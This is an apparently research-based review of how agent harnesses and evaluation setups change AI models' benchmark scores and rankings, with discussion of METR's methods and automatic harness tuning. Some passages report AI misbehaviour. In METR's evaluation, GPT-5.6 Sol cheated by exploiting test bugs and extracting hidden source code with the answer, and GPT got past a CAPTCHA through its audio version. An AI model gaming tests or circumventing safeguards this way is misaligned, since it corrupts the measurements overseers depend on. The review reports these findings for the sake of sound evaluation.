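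Some cases are harder to decide. GPT avoided hanging commands by setting its own time limits, and a default limit would remove an advantage it had earned. With the repetition detector, Kimi and OpenHands are both at fault, since Kimi made the malformed request and OpenHands ended the run. Li and colleagues suggest returning a clear error and a warning before ending the run. That seems right, because the model still fails if it ignores them.

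A repair can also raise a score by pushing a model to continue past a point where many users would want it to stop. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) in three harnesses and each time stopped to ask the user to complete it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there. openJiuwen sent a standard message to continue, and GPT then passed the CAPTCHA by transcribing its audio version and completed the task.

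In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated tasks in simulated services, evaluators repair integration bugs that stop some models from running correctly, and they retry runs that fail because of the model's provider, the container or the scoring program. They count malformed output, overflowing context and exhausted budgets as the agent's own failures. Li and colleagues also reran tasks after infrastructure failures, but they scored some interrupted runs as failures because they reasoned that a resilient harness would have recovered. Dropped connections from the provider affected 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench, so its 11.1% there is a poor measure of the model, though it may be a fair score for the product. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which also finds rankings that reverse between harnesses, reports valid completion separately from task performance, so readers can distinguish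 runs that broke down from runs that finished with a wrong answer.

### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and analysis plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data, which limits the freedom to pick out a striking comparison afterwards. GAIA questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in every harness. The first of the three harnesses, ReAct, was a simple loop of reasoning and tool use. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

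During the experiment, an error code in Anthropic's web-fetching service ended 314 Claude runs. The Level 2 scores below show Claude Opus 4.7 both with those runs counted as failures and with them left out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, errors as failures | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, errors left out | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
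| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

When the errors are left out, Claude's best and worst harnesses are 28 points apart, and each harness has a different leader. Counting the errors as failures narrows Claude's gap to 14 points and puts it last of these three models in every harness. Claude is therefore either first or last in the planner-actor-rater harness, depending on how one software fault is treated. Its true scores probably lie between the two sets. The fault mostly occurred after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the conversation, so leaving out those runs probably removes long attempts at difficult questions.

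Unlike the other two harnesses, the ReAct harness also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning harnesses had identical tools and still suited different models. At Level 2, Gemini scored 11 points higher when it planned before executing, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points lower (26 with the errors left out). None of the 95% intervals for these differences includes zero. Across the whole experiment, a test for interaction between model and harness gave p < 0.0001 however Starace treated the errors.

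Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the errors left out, this was true of the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. These experiments ran with the models' reasoning mode off, contrary to the original design. A harness that makes a model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before it acts.

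### Why the rerun test found so little

In Liu and Han's rerun test, changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same harness. Model strength can't explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same in all three of their harnesses, while Claude Opus 5 varied by 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4.

The tasks clearly matter, since the same two models in the same two harnesses shifted by 38 points on Terminal-Bench 4 but only by 11 and 8 on the other two benchmarks. But command-line work alone isn't enough to produce a large effect. Liu and Han also ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once on 50 tasks from the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it passed 19 or 20 in every harness. A difference of 10 points could go unnoticed with 50 tasks, but a difference of 30 points would probably have shown.

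The evidence that run length explains the difference is weak, although longer runs do give a harness more chances to lose information or end a run badly. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT averaged about 41 model calls per task in Pi and 189 in DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged between 88 and 141 on the hard SWE-bench tasks, so the Terminal-Bench runs weren't clearly longer. Compaction didn't produce Kimi's lead in openJiuwen either, since openJiuwen compressed the conversation on only one of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks.

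Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested a different kind of length by giving an agent 20 programming requests in a row, each building on the code left by the last. They compared mini-SWE-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi on 58 of these chains. A strict score required every request to pass when first attempted and nothing to break afterwards. On that score, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within five points of their mini-SWE-agent results in Codex and OpenHands, but not in Pi. On a looser score, which checks only the final code, GLM-5.3-Flash did significantly worse in all three than in mini-SWE-agent, by as much as 29 points. So a long series of requests doesn't make the harness important for every model. But each request started a new conversation, so the experiment doesn't test very long conversations.

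The choice of harnesses is another likely reason. Liu and Han did not use Pi, OpenHands or openJiuwen, and Pi is the exception in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment too. But Pan, Yang and colleagues found no clear disadvantage for Pi on SWE-bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.0, so its defaults may do harm only on some tasks. Commands are more likely to hang when a task involves servers, simulators or graphics programs than when it involves editing a file and running its tests. That would explain why the harness's effect depends on the task, but nobody has tested it directly. Other harnesses can have similar trouble. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 timed out on 46% of its runs in the Terminus 2 harness, compared with 12 to 13% in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands.

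The best direct evidence is for unrepaired faults. Liu and Han installed OpenCode's search program in advance because OpenCode normally downloads it at first use and the agents had no internet access. Without that repair, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the 45 hard tasks and about two points lower on the large set. Chance could produce an 11-point difference on so few tasks, but an evaluator who had left the fault in could have reported it as a harness effect. Repairs don't always bring harnesses' scores closer together. In Starace's experiment, leaving out the runs that ended in errors doubled Claude's gap between harnesses.

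The clearest test of a single mechanism comes from much smaller models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness for models that run on a laptop. It checks the agent's files before accepting that a task is finished. A model of about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in this harness, against 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three harnesses, 53 of the model's 54 attempts stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least ninety minutes. In a separate experiment on 18 new tasks, switching off five of Mingbird's six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). This is good evidence that the checks help small models, but leading models stop early far less often.

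A similar experiment could settle much of the question for Claude and GPT, but Li and colleagues didn't run it. It would rerun Pi with a default time limit and a prompt to continue after truncated replies. If those two changes removed most of Claude's 30-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 4, the cause would mostly be a harness fault that an evaluator could fix. If the deficit remained, Claude would be a poor fit for Pi for reasons no one has yet identified.

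## Vendor harness against neutral harness, with the model held fixed

In Li and colleagues' grid, Claude Opus 5 scored 5 to 8 points higher in Claude Code than its average in four other harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra gained almost nothing from Codex. Several other teams have tested whether a vendor's own harness helps its model, and their results differ, partly because they compared the vendor's harness with different kinds of alternatives.

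### Claude and GPT on 80 private tasks

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) is the most direct test. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same 80 programming tasks, twice in each of two harnesses. One was the vendor's own agent kit, the version of Claude Code or Codex for developers. The other was deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from many vendors. The suite is private, so neither model is likely to have seen the tasks in training. Three codebases belonging to Arjmandi's employer, evolutionID, supplied 61 of the tasks, and the other 19 were contest problems that appeared at least a month after the models' training data ended.

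| Model | Tasks | Vendor's kit | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| | 61 repository | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| | 19 contest | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| | 61 repository | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
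| | 19 contest | 100% | 100% | 0 | none |

Neither model shows a clear average advantage in its vendor's harness, but the intervals are wide enough that a five-point advantage would fit the results for both models.

The choice of tasks probably tilts Claude's comparison slightly towards deepagents. Arjmandi first ran a larger suite of 256 tasks once in each vendor's kit, then kept all 24 tasks that only one of the two passed, 28 that both passed and 28 that both failed. Claude had passed 54% of the full suite in its own kit but only 44% of the kept tasks (calculated from those counts), while GPT's share barely changed, from 58% to 56%. Some of Claude's extra failures may be specific to its kit, and the selection did not disadvantage deepagents in the same way.

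The treatment of unfinished runs matters more. Each run had 20 minutes, and with Claude, deepagents reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs while Anthropic's kit reached it once. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of the 32 deepagents runs passed. A plan that Arjmandi deposited in June would have counted all unfinished runs as failures. Under that rule, Claude would score 5.6 points higher in its vendor's kit than in deepagents, and GPT 3.1 points higher in its own vendor's kit, though differences of that size could still be chance. A longer limit might instead help deepagents, which could have finished some of the other 21 runs. The tie therefore applies only to code produced within 20 minutes. The median completed Claude run was faster in Anthropic's kit, at 392 seconds compared with 596 in deepagents.

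### A split chosen after seeing the data

Claude's small average deficit combines two large effects in opposite directions:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × (+23.7) ≈ −1.25

The sign of the average depends on the mix of tasks. With the full suite's 179 repository tasks and 77 contest problems, the same two effects would average about +0.8.

To test whether the difference between the two kinds of task could be due to chance, Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the 80 tasks many times. About 0.3% of shuffles produced a contrast as large as the real one (p = 0.003). However, this p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the split in advance, and Arjmandi chose it after seeing the results for each group of tasks. Three codebases and a set of contest problems can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and the tasks could also be split by programming language, length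 or difficulty. With enough possible splits, one will probably show a large contrast by chance.

This split is more credible than an arbitrary one, because the study's original plan predicted that any native advantage would concentrate in certain types of task, and because Claude did worse in its vendor's harness on all three codebases. Multiplying the p-value by seven to allow for the seven possible splits still gives 0.02. But the number of splits Arjmandi considered can no longer be determined, and the lead on contest problems is four and a half tasks out of 19. GPT's results can't test the split, because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. A replication would need to fix the split beforehand and use many more contest problems. Until then, the result is a good reason to report kinds of task separately, but not to choose Claude Code for contest problems.

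### Other tests against neutral harnesses

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tests how well a model can improve another agent's harness. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieves on held-out tasks. The team tested two Claude models, two GPT models and Kimi K3 in their native harnesses, in OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent. They ran each combination three times on each of four benchmarks.

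The native harness beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons. Against mini-SWE-agent it won 6, lost 13 and tied 1. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The results again depended on the task. When the agent under improvement answered GAIA's general questions, the native harness beat OpenCode for all five models and mini-SWE-agent for four. When the agent did research in a fixed collection of documents, the native harness lost to mini-SWE-agent for every model, by as much as 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

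Ursekar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should compare models in shared harnesses and not treat native tooling as part of the model. Their results only partly support this, because the three middle models rank in a different order in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The choice of shared harness therefore still affects how models with similar scores rank.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other office services to compare a neutral harness, OpenClaw, with the native harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Without added instructions, models completed 4 to 29 percentage points more of the ordinary office tasks in their native harnesses. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30% of attempts in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw.

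The team then gave every agent documentation for the services and ten general rules, such as processing every item in a list. The difference between native and neutral harnesses shrank to at most six points in either direction, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 64% in Claude Code and 63% in OpenClaw. The team attributes the original difference to tool descriptions in the native harnesses that show a model how to begin. Without the documentation and rules, 39 to 65% of runs in OpenClaw ended within three steps.

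That explanation is convincing, and it has little to do with co-design. If training in Codex had made GPT-5.4 depend on Codex, much of the 29-point gap should have remained even with the documentation. The team wrote its rules after studying failures on these same tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks. Still, the experiment shows that an evaluator can mistake missing instructions for a poor fit between model and harness.

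Both of these studies used someone else's neutral harness for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose harnesses in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

### Tests against a competitor's harness

Comparing a native harness only with a rival vendor's can overstate the native harness's advantage. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks. GPT's average score was 0.019 higher in its native Codex than in Claude Code, and Kimi's was 0.055 higher in its native Kimi Code. Their averages in the neutral OpenCode were also higher than in Claude Code, by 0.014 and 0.046. The native harnesses therefore beat the neutral one by only 0.005 and 0.009, so most of their apparent advantage came from the two models scoring lower in Claude Code. The models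 ranked in the same order in every setting.

The largest gap comes from *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 67 multilingual workplace tasks. Agents earn partial credit, and each score below is the average over all tasks in the best of three runs. Hermes and OpenClaw are the neutral harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
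| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.225 lower in Codex than in Claude Code, but only 0.118 lower in Hermes. The older Opus 4.7 does as well in Hermes as in Claude Code. Both Claude models do worst in Codex, but GLM-5.2, also from an outside vendor, scores 0.887 there, its best result in the four harnesses. Codex's tools may suit Claude poorly, but the experiment doesn't isolate a cause. GPT-5.5 scores about the same in Codex and Claude Code, and does best in Hermes.

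The 0.923 is less reliable because of an oddity in the team's best-of-three scores. These average the best of three attempts on each task, so they should be clearly higher than any single run. In Codex, the best-of-three score is higher by 0.088 for Opus 4.8 and 0.097 for GPT-5.5, but in Claude Code it is higher by only 0.004 for Opus 4.8 and not at all for GPT-5.5. Either Claude Code's runs were remarkably consistent or the team collected them in an unusual way.

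### Tests by authors with something to promote

Ursekar and colleagues were not promoting any of the harnesses they compared, and neither were *ClawsBench* and *PolyWorkBench*. Arjmandi's employer made neither deepagents nor the vendors' kits, but it runs several harnesses on its own platform, so it may benefit if they are interchangeable. Other comparisons come from developers with a more direct interest in the results.

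*EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's own harness, EvoX, with five others on six models, using 691 combinations of task and model, or about 115 tasks per model. EvoX came first overall with 56.2%, just ahead of Pi at 55.9%. But Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5, at 74.8%, and Codex was the best for GPT-6 Astra, at 80.2% against 78.5% for EvoX. These two findings are more believable because the team had an interest in EvoX doing best.

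Codex's lead over EvoX is only about two tasks, too small to mean much by itself. The result is interesting because Codex came last of the six harnesses when averaged over all models, at 49.6%. A lead with its own vendor's model could just mean that the vendor writes good software, but good software would help every model. Co-design should produce the pattern seen here, where the harness is strongest with its own vendor's model and weakest overall.

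Another result favoring the native harness is harder to interpret. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek Harness with three specialized harnesses on 16 machine-learning competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. The score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal.

| Harness | Time allowed | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
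|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness (native) | 6 hours | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 hours | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 hours | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours | 6.3% | 37.5% |

Two of the three specialized harnesses matched or beat the native one with the older model, but all three fell 8.3 to 39.6 points behind it with the newer model, despite having two to four times as long. The team reports the same pattern for four GPT models. It calls this harness staleness, meaning that guidance that helped a weak model hinders a strong one. It also attributes the native harness's advantage to the model becoming fitted to it during training.

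The results support staleness as an explanation better than they support fit. All three rival harnesses were specialized, so the experiment can't show whether DeepSeek's model would have done just as well in a general-purpose neutral harness. The team had also switched off the task-specific knowledge that the specialized harnesses normally start with. With 16 competitions, one medal is worth 6.3 points, so the gap to ScienceFlow is little more than one medal. The team also has an interest in the result, because its paper promotes a method in which two agents take turns, each in its native harness.

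A larger experiment on the same DeepSeek model includes the missing rivals. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran three models in seven mostly general-purpose harnesses on 350 software repairs, three times each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 76.5% in DeepSeek Harness and 81.7% in Hermes. DeepSeek Harness came fourth of seven with every model, and it trailed Hermes by 4.0 points with GLM 5.1, 6.0 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 5.2 with DeepSeek's own model. If the native harness had a special fit, its deficit should have been clearly smaller with DeepSeek's model than with the others. (Some of the team work for the maker of another harness, OpenSquilla, but left it out of this comparison.)

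### The adapter problem

All these comparisons depend on adapters, the code that hands a benchmark task to a harness, starts the harness and collects the result. To measure the adapter's effect, Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw on the same 350 repairs with two different adapters. The model solved 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one.

With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its fix as a patch. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and the benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the patches the model submitted. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software generated the patch from those edits. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

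By a rough calculation, unusable patches account for most of the gap. About 31% of the minimal adapter's patches were usable, and it solved 19.3% of all tasks, so roughly 62% of its usable patches worked. For the full adapter, the figure is about 72%. Someone who saw only the 19.3% could easily have concluded that GLM 5.1 doesn't suit OpenClaw, or that OpenClaw is bad for programming.

Adapter faults probably exaggerate native advantages more often than they hide them. A vendor builds and tests its harness with its own models, while a neutral or competing harness often needs extra code to translate between message formats. Claude's poor scores in Codex could be partly due to such a translation layer. Accounting errors can also exaggerate a native advantage. Arjmandi's software counted stored input twice for deepagents but not for the vendors' kits. An August version of the study relied on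 those records and put the cost of a solved task in deepagents at 2.6 times the native cost for Claude and 1.8 times for GPT. In the corrected version, the ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Claude and 1.2 for GPT, and it is unclear which harness was cheaper for Claude because some usage records are missing.

Some faults in the setup raise an agent's score instead of lowering it. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their tasks still contained later versions of the code, including the official fix. Removing those versions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0, with both models in OpenClaw. An evaluator who removed them for one harness but not another could therefore create a score gap that neither harness caused.

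### When a native advantage appears

Native harnesses have their largest leads when the rival harness lacks basic instructions, comes from a competing vendor or connects badly to the benchmark. An evaluator can add the missing instructions, fix the connection and choose a neutral harness over a competitor's. After that, the evidence for a general native advantage is weak. Arjmandi and Ursekar and colleagues found none on average, *ClawsBench* reports a remaining difference of six points or less, and DeepSeek Harness gives DeepSeek's model no special advantage on software repairs.

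The exceptions mostly involve Claude. It did best in Claude Code in the *EvoX* comparison and on two of the three benchmarks in the 66-pairing grid. Opus 4.8 also did best in Claude Code on *PolyWorkBench*. But Claude did worse in Anthropic's kit on Arjmandi's repository tasks, and Liu and Han found at most a small lead for Claude Code on SWE-bench. GPT models had only one clear lead in a native harness over a neutral one, and it disappeared when OpenClaw got its instructions.

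If Claude sometimes loses five or more points outside Claude Code and GPT loses almost nothing outside Codex, then testing both models in the same neutral harness will sometimes lower Claude's score relative to GPT's. How often that happens depends on the task.

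## METR's own scaffolds, and tuning a harness for each model

METR compares agents by time horizon instead of pass rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates this horizon by running the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fitting a curve that relates success to human completion time.

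METR takes most of its measurements in two general harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and another group rates the proposals. The harness then carries out only the top-rated action. METR built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general. METR has not tuned either harness for one vendor's models.

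### Claude Code and Codex against ReAct and Triframe

Claude Code and Codex have had far more engineering work than METR's own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, so sceptics suspected that METR's were holding models back. METR tested this in its note of 13 February 2026. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex for comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

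A bootstrap sample imitates a repeat of the experiment. METR (2026) describes its usual procedure as drawing task families at random from the suite, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculating the time horizon from the result. A figure of 50.7% is close to an even split. At 14.5%, Triframe is ahead of Codex in about six samples out of seven, a lead of roughly one standard deviation. This favours Triframe but is well short of statistical significance.

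Time horizons have wide margins of error, so neither figure shows that the harnesses are equally good. METR normally resamples each model's results independently. If it did so here, it did not account for both agents attempting the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison could have detected a smaller difference.

METR made some effort to get the vendors' harnesses working. It added messages telling the agent how many tokens remained and retried requests that timed out. It also read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own harnesses, found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Because METR looked for faults where the vendors' harnesses had done badly, any bias from this search probably favoured the vendors' harnesses.

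Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the tie.

The transcripts suggest a different handicap. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used with a person checking in, but no one did so during these runs. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report that offered to do more, such as committing its changes, if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers. METR thinks extra prompting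 against giving up early could moderately improve the vendors' harnesses.

METR also admits that it ran GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI specialized for this kind of work. It doubts that the specialized model would have more than twice the time horizon. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, so a harness effect just under METR's bound could hide almost four months of progress. A little evidence suggests the effect is smaller. METR had tried Codex earlier, for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses. Early trials of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 gave the same result.

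### METR's later measurements

METR compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 using a different neutral harness for each, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary measurements supported that choice, as each model seemed to do better in the harness it was given. This is a step towards a best-harness design, since neither model has to work in the harness that suits it less.

METR has since described this as its general practice. It first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks to pick a harness and fix minor faults. The candidate harnesses include Claude Code, Codex, ReAct and Triframe. METR then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, and checks for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens.

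The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a harness could affect a time horizon without changing a model's ability. OpenAI gave METR a guide for setting up Codex, but the published results are from ReAct, where METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model tested in that harness (METR, 2026). Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

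METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, if attempts that involve cheating count as failures. The estimate is 71 hours if METR discards those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also believes that the prompts in a harness can affect how often a model cheats. Two harnesses that brought out the same skill but different amounts of cheating could therefore produce very different time horizons, and an evaluator might mistakenly conclude that one harness elicits more skill than the other.

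The tasks now limit how well METR can measure the newest models. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used for these estimates. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. In November, METR (2026) published conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it based mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

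A better harness can't add much where a model already solves nearly everything, so the February tie is weak evidence about Claude 5 or GPT-6 models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports newer measurements. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Those tasks would suit a repeat of the comparison better.

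### What equal effort would mean

Choosing a harness for each model matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a shared harness that lacks something one model needs makes that model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", because the score doesn't measure the ability the evaluator makes claims about.

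However, scores from different harnesses also reflect how much effort the evaluator put into each one. OpenAI accepts this, and recommends labelling such results as comparisons of systems or of strong elicitation. For controlled comparisons, it recommends a shared harness or a small set of standard ones chosen in advance, and cites METR's use of ReAct and Triframe as a suitable example. It says that building a custom harness for every system and task is impractical.

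OpenAI also asks evaluators to include a baseline run in Codex when they test its models, which is a reasonable minimum because many users will run the models there. OpenAI also suggests that Codex could serve as the shared harness for different vendors' coding agents. That is less neutral, because OpenAI trains models to work in Codex, and both Claude models did worst there in *PolyWorkBench*.

There is no good unit for measuring the effort that goes into tuning a harness, but an evaluator can at least follow the same procedure for every model. An older set of guidelines from METR (2024) describes one, in which the evaluator runs the model on development tasks, sorts its failures by cause, and works on them until it has dealt with every major type, or with the five most important if fixing those only exposes new ones.

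The evaluator treats failures differently depending on their cause. A failure is spurious if it has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, as when the harness cuts off the instructions. The evaluator may fix spurious failures even during the final test. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, has no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce real failures on the development tasks but counts them in the final score. Other failures fall between these two kinds because a change that helps on one task might hurt on another. For example, checking every step may help a model avoid errors on short tasks but make it run out of tokens on long ones.

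An outsider can check much of this by reading the transcripts of failed runs. METR called its categories informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by these guidelines, but they are still useful for judging its later work. The guidelines list waiting for a user's approval as a spurious failure, so an evaluator following them strictly would have added a prompt to stop GPT-5 from deferring to an absent user in Codex. The February comparison did not include such a prompt, so it tested Codex close to its standard form, and Codex at its best might have scored higher.

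Following the same procedure doesn't guarantee that each model ends up equally close to its limit. METR's guidelines suggest a more direct but expensive check, in which another team tries to improve the result substantially. For a comparison, that team would need to work on both models. If it could add ten points to one model's score and only one to the other's, the original comparison was unfair, however many hours the evaluator had spent on each.

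### Why the best of several scores is too high

Even with equal effort, picking the highest score introduces selection bias. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% in each of four harnesses, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of three points, about what a 13% flip rate produces on 72 tasks. The evaluator runs the model once in each harness and reports the best result.

With normally distributed errors, the highest of four independent scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the true value:

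expected best score ≈ 60 + 1.03 × 3 = 63.1%

None of the harnesses is better than the others, yet the reported score is about three points too high. The bias increases with the number of harnesses tried.

| Equally good harnesses tried | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |

A rival with a true pass rate of 62%, tested in a single harness, would on average score a point below this model despite really being two points better. Trying both models in four harnesses would cancel the bias on average, provided their scores are equally noisy and the harnesses differ by similar amounts. If one harness really is ten points better for a model, it will nearly always score highest, and luck will add almost nothing to that score.

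Running the chosen harness again removes the lucky part of the score, but the evaluator may still have adjusted the harness to suit those particular tasks. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another deals with both problems, which is why METR keeps its development and test sets separate. However, scoring on fewer tasks makes the final score noisier. Using half of a benchmark's tasks for selection makes the score's standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

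### Automatic tuning

Adjusting a harness by hand for every new model is slow, so several teams have automated it. In harness evolution, an AI agent reads transcripts of a model's attempts, edits the harness, tests the new version and repeats. This could give evaluators a clearer measure of tuning effort, since they could use the same tuning program and number of trial runs for every model. The main uncertainty is whether the improvements carry over to tasks that weren't used for tuning.

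Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a tuning method called AHE on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran it for five rounds and compared it with making five attempts at each task in the original harness. The scores below are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the model itself chose the best of its five attempts. With access, an attempt that passed was selected if there was one.

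| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Tuned harness, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Tuning with the tests added 2.1 points, which is only about 1.3 standard deviations at a flip rate of 13%, and the gain was measured on the same tasks that guided the tuning. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts passes, harness evolution reaches 79.0%, less than the 82.0% from repeated attempts in the original harness. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues used separate tasks for tuning and final testing, the method's advantage did not generalize. They did find larger benefits in long games. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement of the answers by 80%.

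The same amount of tuning also affected the two models differently. Without the tests, Opus 4.6 gained 1.5 points and GPT-5.4 lost 5.6, which turned GPT's lead of 5.4 points into a deficit of 1.7. The change is just under two standard deviations at the same flip rate, so it may be chance. With the tests, GPT kept almost all of its lead. Still, an evaluator who reported only the tuned scores without the tests would have ranked Opus ahead of GPT.

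Two newer methods reportedly produce gains that do transfer, and both restrict what the tuning program may change. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejects any edit that names a particular task or test, or that responds to words found only in certain tasks. It also asks the model where the harness hindered it, and keeps only complaints that the transcript supports. The program tunes tools and instructions separately, then merges the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and the paper reports that the improved harness also helped on held-out tasks and with other models.

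Part of that gain probably came from a weak starting point, since HarnessCompass began with one shell tool and a short prompt, which left many obvious improvements to make. The gains also transfer to other models, which makes the method less relevant to model-specific tuning, because an evaluator can put a change that helps every model into a common harness.

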